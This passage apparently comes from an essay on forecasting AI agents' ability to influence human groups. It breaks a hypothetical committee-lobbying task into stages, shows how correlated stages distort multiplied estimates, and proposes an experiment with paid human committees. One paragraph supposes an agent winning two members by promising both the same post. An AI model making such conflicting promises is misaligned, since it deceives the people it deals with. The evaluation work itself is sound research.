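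OpenAI's framework thus emphasises reach, Google's effect in conversation, and Anthropic's scaling policy willingness. None of the three sets a level for skill at choosing whom to approach or holding a coalition together. Such a level wouldn't be hard to write. OpenAI's highest tier for cyberattacks already includes "self-directed campaign orchestration" as an example, and a similar phrase could describe an agent that recruits people.

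### Forecasting the dog bylaw

Suppose a resident asks an agent to get the dog bylaw through the co-operative's volunteer committee within 30 days. The request is harmless, so we can assume the agent is willing to try. The agent then has to get through four stages. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions.

- **Access.** Enough members read the agent's messages and answer them (0.5).
- **Finding the key members.** Given access, the agent works out whose votes will decide the matter and when to approach them (0.6).
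- **Persuading them.** Given that it has found them, they agree to support the bylaw (0.7).
- **Keeping them.** Given that they have agreed, they still support it when the committee votes (0.5).

We can multiply these probabilities because each is conditional on success at the previous stage. The bylaw passes with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, so the agent will probably fail even though it has at least an even chance at every stage.

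| Change to the forecast | Chance that the bylaw passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Persuading rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Finding the key members rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.158 |
| Access rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.189 |
| Keeping them rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.189 |

Even an agent that persuaded every key member it approached would succeed only 15% of the time. Improving a stage multiplies the forecast by the ratio of that stage's new probability to its old one, so improving the weakest stages can raise the forecast most. If AI is already better at persuasion than at the other three stages, another rise in persuasion scores should change a forecast like this very little. A tool that helped the agent remember what it had promised to whom could change it more.

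The result is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. The true probability is about 0.05 if every estimate is 0.1 too high, and about 0.20 if every estimate is 0.1 too low, so the estimates don't justify a figure as precise as 10.5%.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities also counts only one way of succeeding. The bylaw might pass even if the agent fails to win over the key members, perhaps because an opponent misses the meeting or another resident proposes a compromise. If that happens in 5% of the cases where the main plan fails, the total probability rises from 0.105 to about 0.15, as much as perfect persuasion would add. Forecasts with many stages tend to be too low when they leave out such alternatives.

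### Stages that share a cause

Forecasters are unlikely to have conditional probabilities like these. They can more easily look up an agent's success rate on a separate test of each stage and multiply the rates, but this can give a very different answer.

Suppose half of all committees are open to dealing with an AI and half are closed. The agent does better at every stage with an open committee, and within each type, success at one stage does not change the chance of success at the next.

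| Stage | Open committee | Closed committee | Average of the two | Given success so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Finding the key members | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Persuading them | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Keeping them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| **Product** | **0.461** | **0.008** | **0.105** | **0.234** |

The four averages are the same as before, and multiplying them again gives 0.105, or 10.5%. But the bylaw passes 46.1% of the time with an open committee and 0.8% of the time with a closed one, which averages 23.4%, more than twice the estimate from multiplying the averages.

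The reason is that success at an early stage is evidence that the committee is open. Once the agent has gained access, the chance that the committee is open rises from 50% to 80%, so the agent is also more likely to succeed at the later stages. Using the averages leaves this out because it amounts to assuming a new committee at each stage.

The agent's ability can also be a shared cause. If we don't know how capable the agent is, its success at finding the key members should make us more confident that it can also keep them. The one-ability view therefore still matters for a forecast with separate parts, because general capability may raise or lower several parts together.

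The multiplied figure can also be too high when a shared cause helps at one stage but hurts at the next. For example, an agent might win over two members by promising both the same committee post. If such tactics cut the chance of keeping supporters from 0.5 to 0.3, the original forecast falls from 0.105 to 0.063, even though the agent's persuasion score would be just as high.

Forecasters can reduce these errors by estimating the stages in order and considering, at each one, what kind of committee and agent would have reached it. Watching agents attempt the whole task would be better still.

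### An experiment that would help to choose

The most useful experiment would score the same models on one-shot persuasion and on swaying a real committee, with human participants in both. It would also help some models with planning and others with persuasion, so that researchers could see which kind of help was needed.

For the persuasion score, each model would talk to individual people about local issues, with a neutral chat as the control. Different participants would form committees of five and spend two weeks deciding how to divide a real sum of money between local causes. Two members of each committee would initially favour the agent's preferred plan, which would need three votes to pass. Members could talk to each other, ignore the agent or make it offers. The agent would decide whom to write to, in what order and what to propose.

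Everyone would know in advance that an AI might contact them. Some committees would have no organiser, which would show how often the plan passes without one, and others would have an experienced human organiser.

The researchers would randomly assign the committees with an AI organiser to four groups.

| | No persuasion help | Persuasion help |
|---|---|---|
| **No planning help** | The agent works alone | Software picks the most persuasive of several drafts of each message |
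| **Planning help** | A human organiser decides whom the agent contacts, when, and what it offers | Both |

The two kinds of help have to stay separate. The software mustn't change whom the agent writes to or what it promises, and the human organiser mustn't write any messages. The researchers could check this by repeating the individual conversations with each kind of help. Only persuasion help should raise the score in them.

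Three days before the vote, the agent would have to stop writing to members, who would then privately record how they intended to vote. Comparing those intentions with the votes would show how much of the agent's support lasted until the vote. Records of which messages members opened and answered would measure reach. The models would also need scores for general capability and for long tasks that don't involve other people, so that researchers could check whether persuasion skill improves the prediction beyond those scores, as in a partial-correlation test.

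The schemes make different predictions about which models would gain most from planning help.

| Scheme | Best predictor of committee results | Models that gain most from planning help |
|---|---|---|
| One social score | The persuasion score alone | Weak persuaders |
| Persuasion plus general planning | The persuasion score and the score on long tasks | Models that do badly on long tasks |
| Six parts | Scores for the individual parts | Models that are poor at reading people or choosing whom to approach, even if they do well on long tasks |

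Suppose the researchers divide the models into those that are good at long tasks and those that are not, then test whether planning help raises the pass rate more in one group than in the other. Assuming that roughly 40% of plans pass, they would need about 750 committees to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. That is 3,750 people, a little over half the number of persuadees in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but each person would be needed for two weeks instead of a quarter of an hour. At £50 each, the payments would come to nearly £190,000. A smaller experiment could detect only larger differences with the same probability.

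Working with paid strangers for two weeks is still easier than working for a month with neighbours who remember last year's argument, but even a simplified committee would be a large improvement on existing tests.

### Which scheme to use

For now, forecasters should estimate each of the six parts, starting from the model's general capability. A model that is stronger overall should get a higher estimate for every part except reach, which depends mainly on the situation, and willingness, which depends on the model's safety training and instructions. Forecasters should then adjust an estimate only when they have direct evidence about that part. A persuasion score should change only the estimate for effect in conversation.

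A forecast should estimate the six parts separately, whether or not they are separate abilities inside the model. The main advantage is that the forecaster has to say where an agent is likely to fail. If the forecast is wrong, it is also easier to see which estimate caused the error.

The proposed experiment could overturn the six-part division. If scores for persuasion and long tasks predicted new models' committee results as accurately as all six parts did, with the same access conditions and models that were willing to try, the two-part scheme would be better because it is simpler. If the persuasion score alone did as well, one social score would be enough.

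An easier experiment could let forecasters drop one of the parts sooner. If several models released in 2026 played the hidden version of MindGames and their success closely followed their scores on long tasks, forecasters would have little reason to measure the ability to read people separately from general planning.
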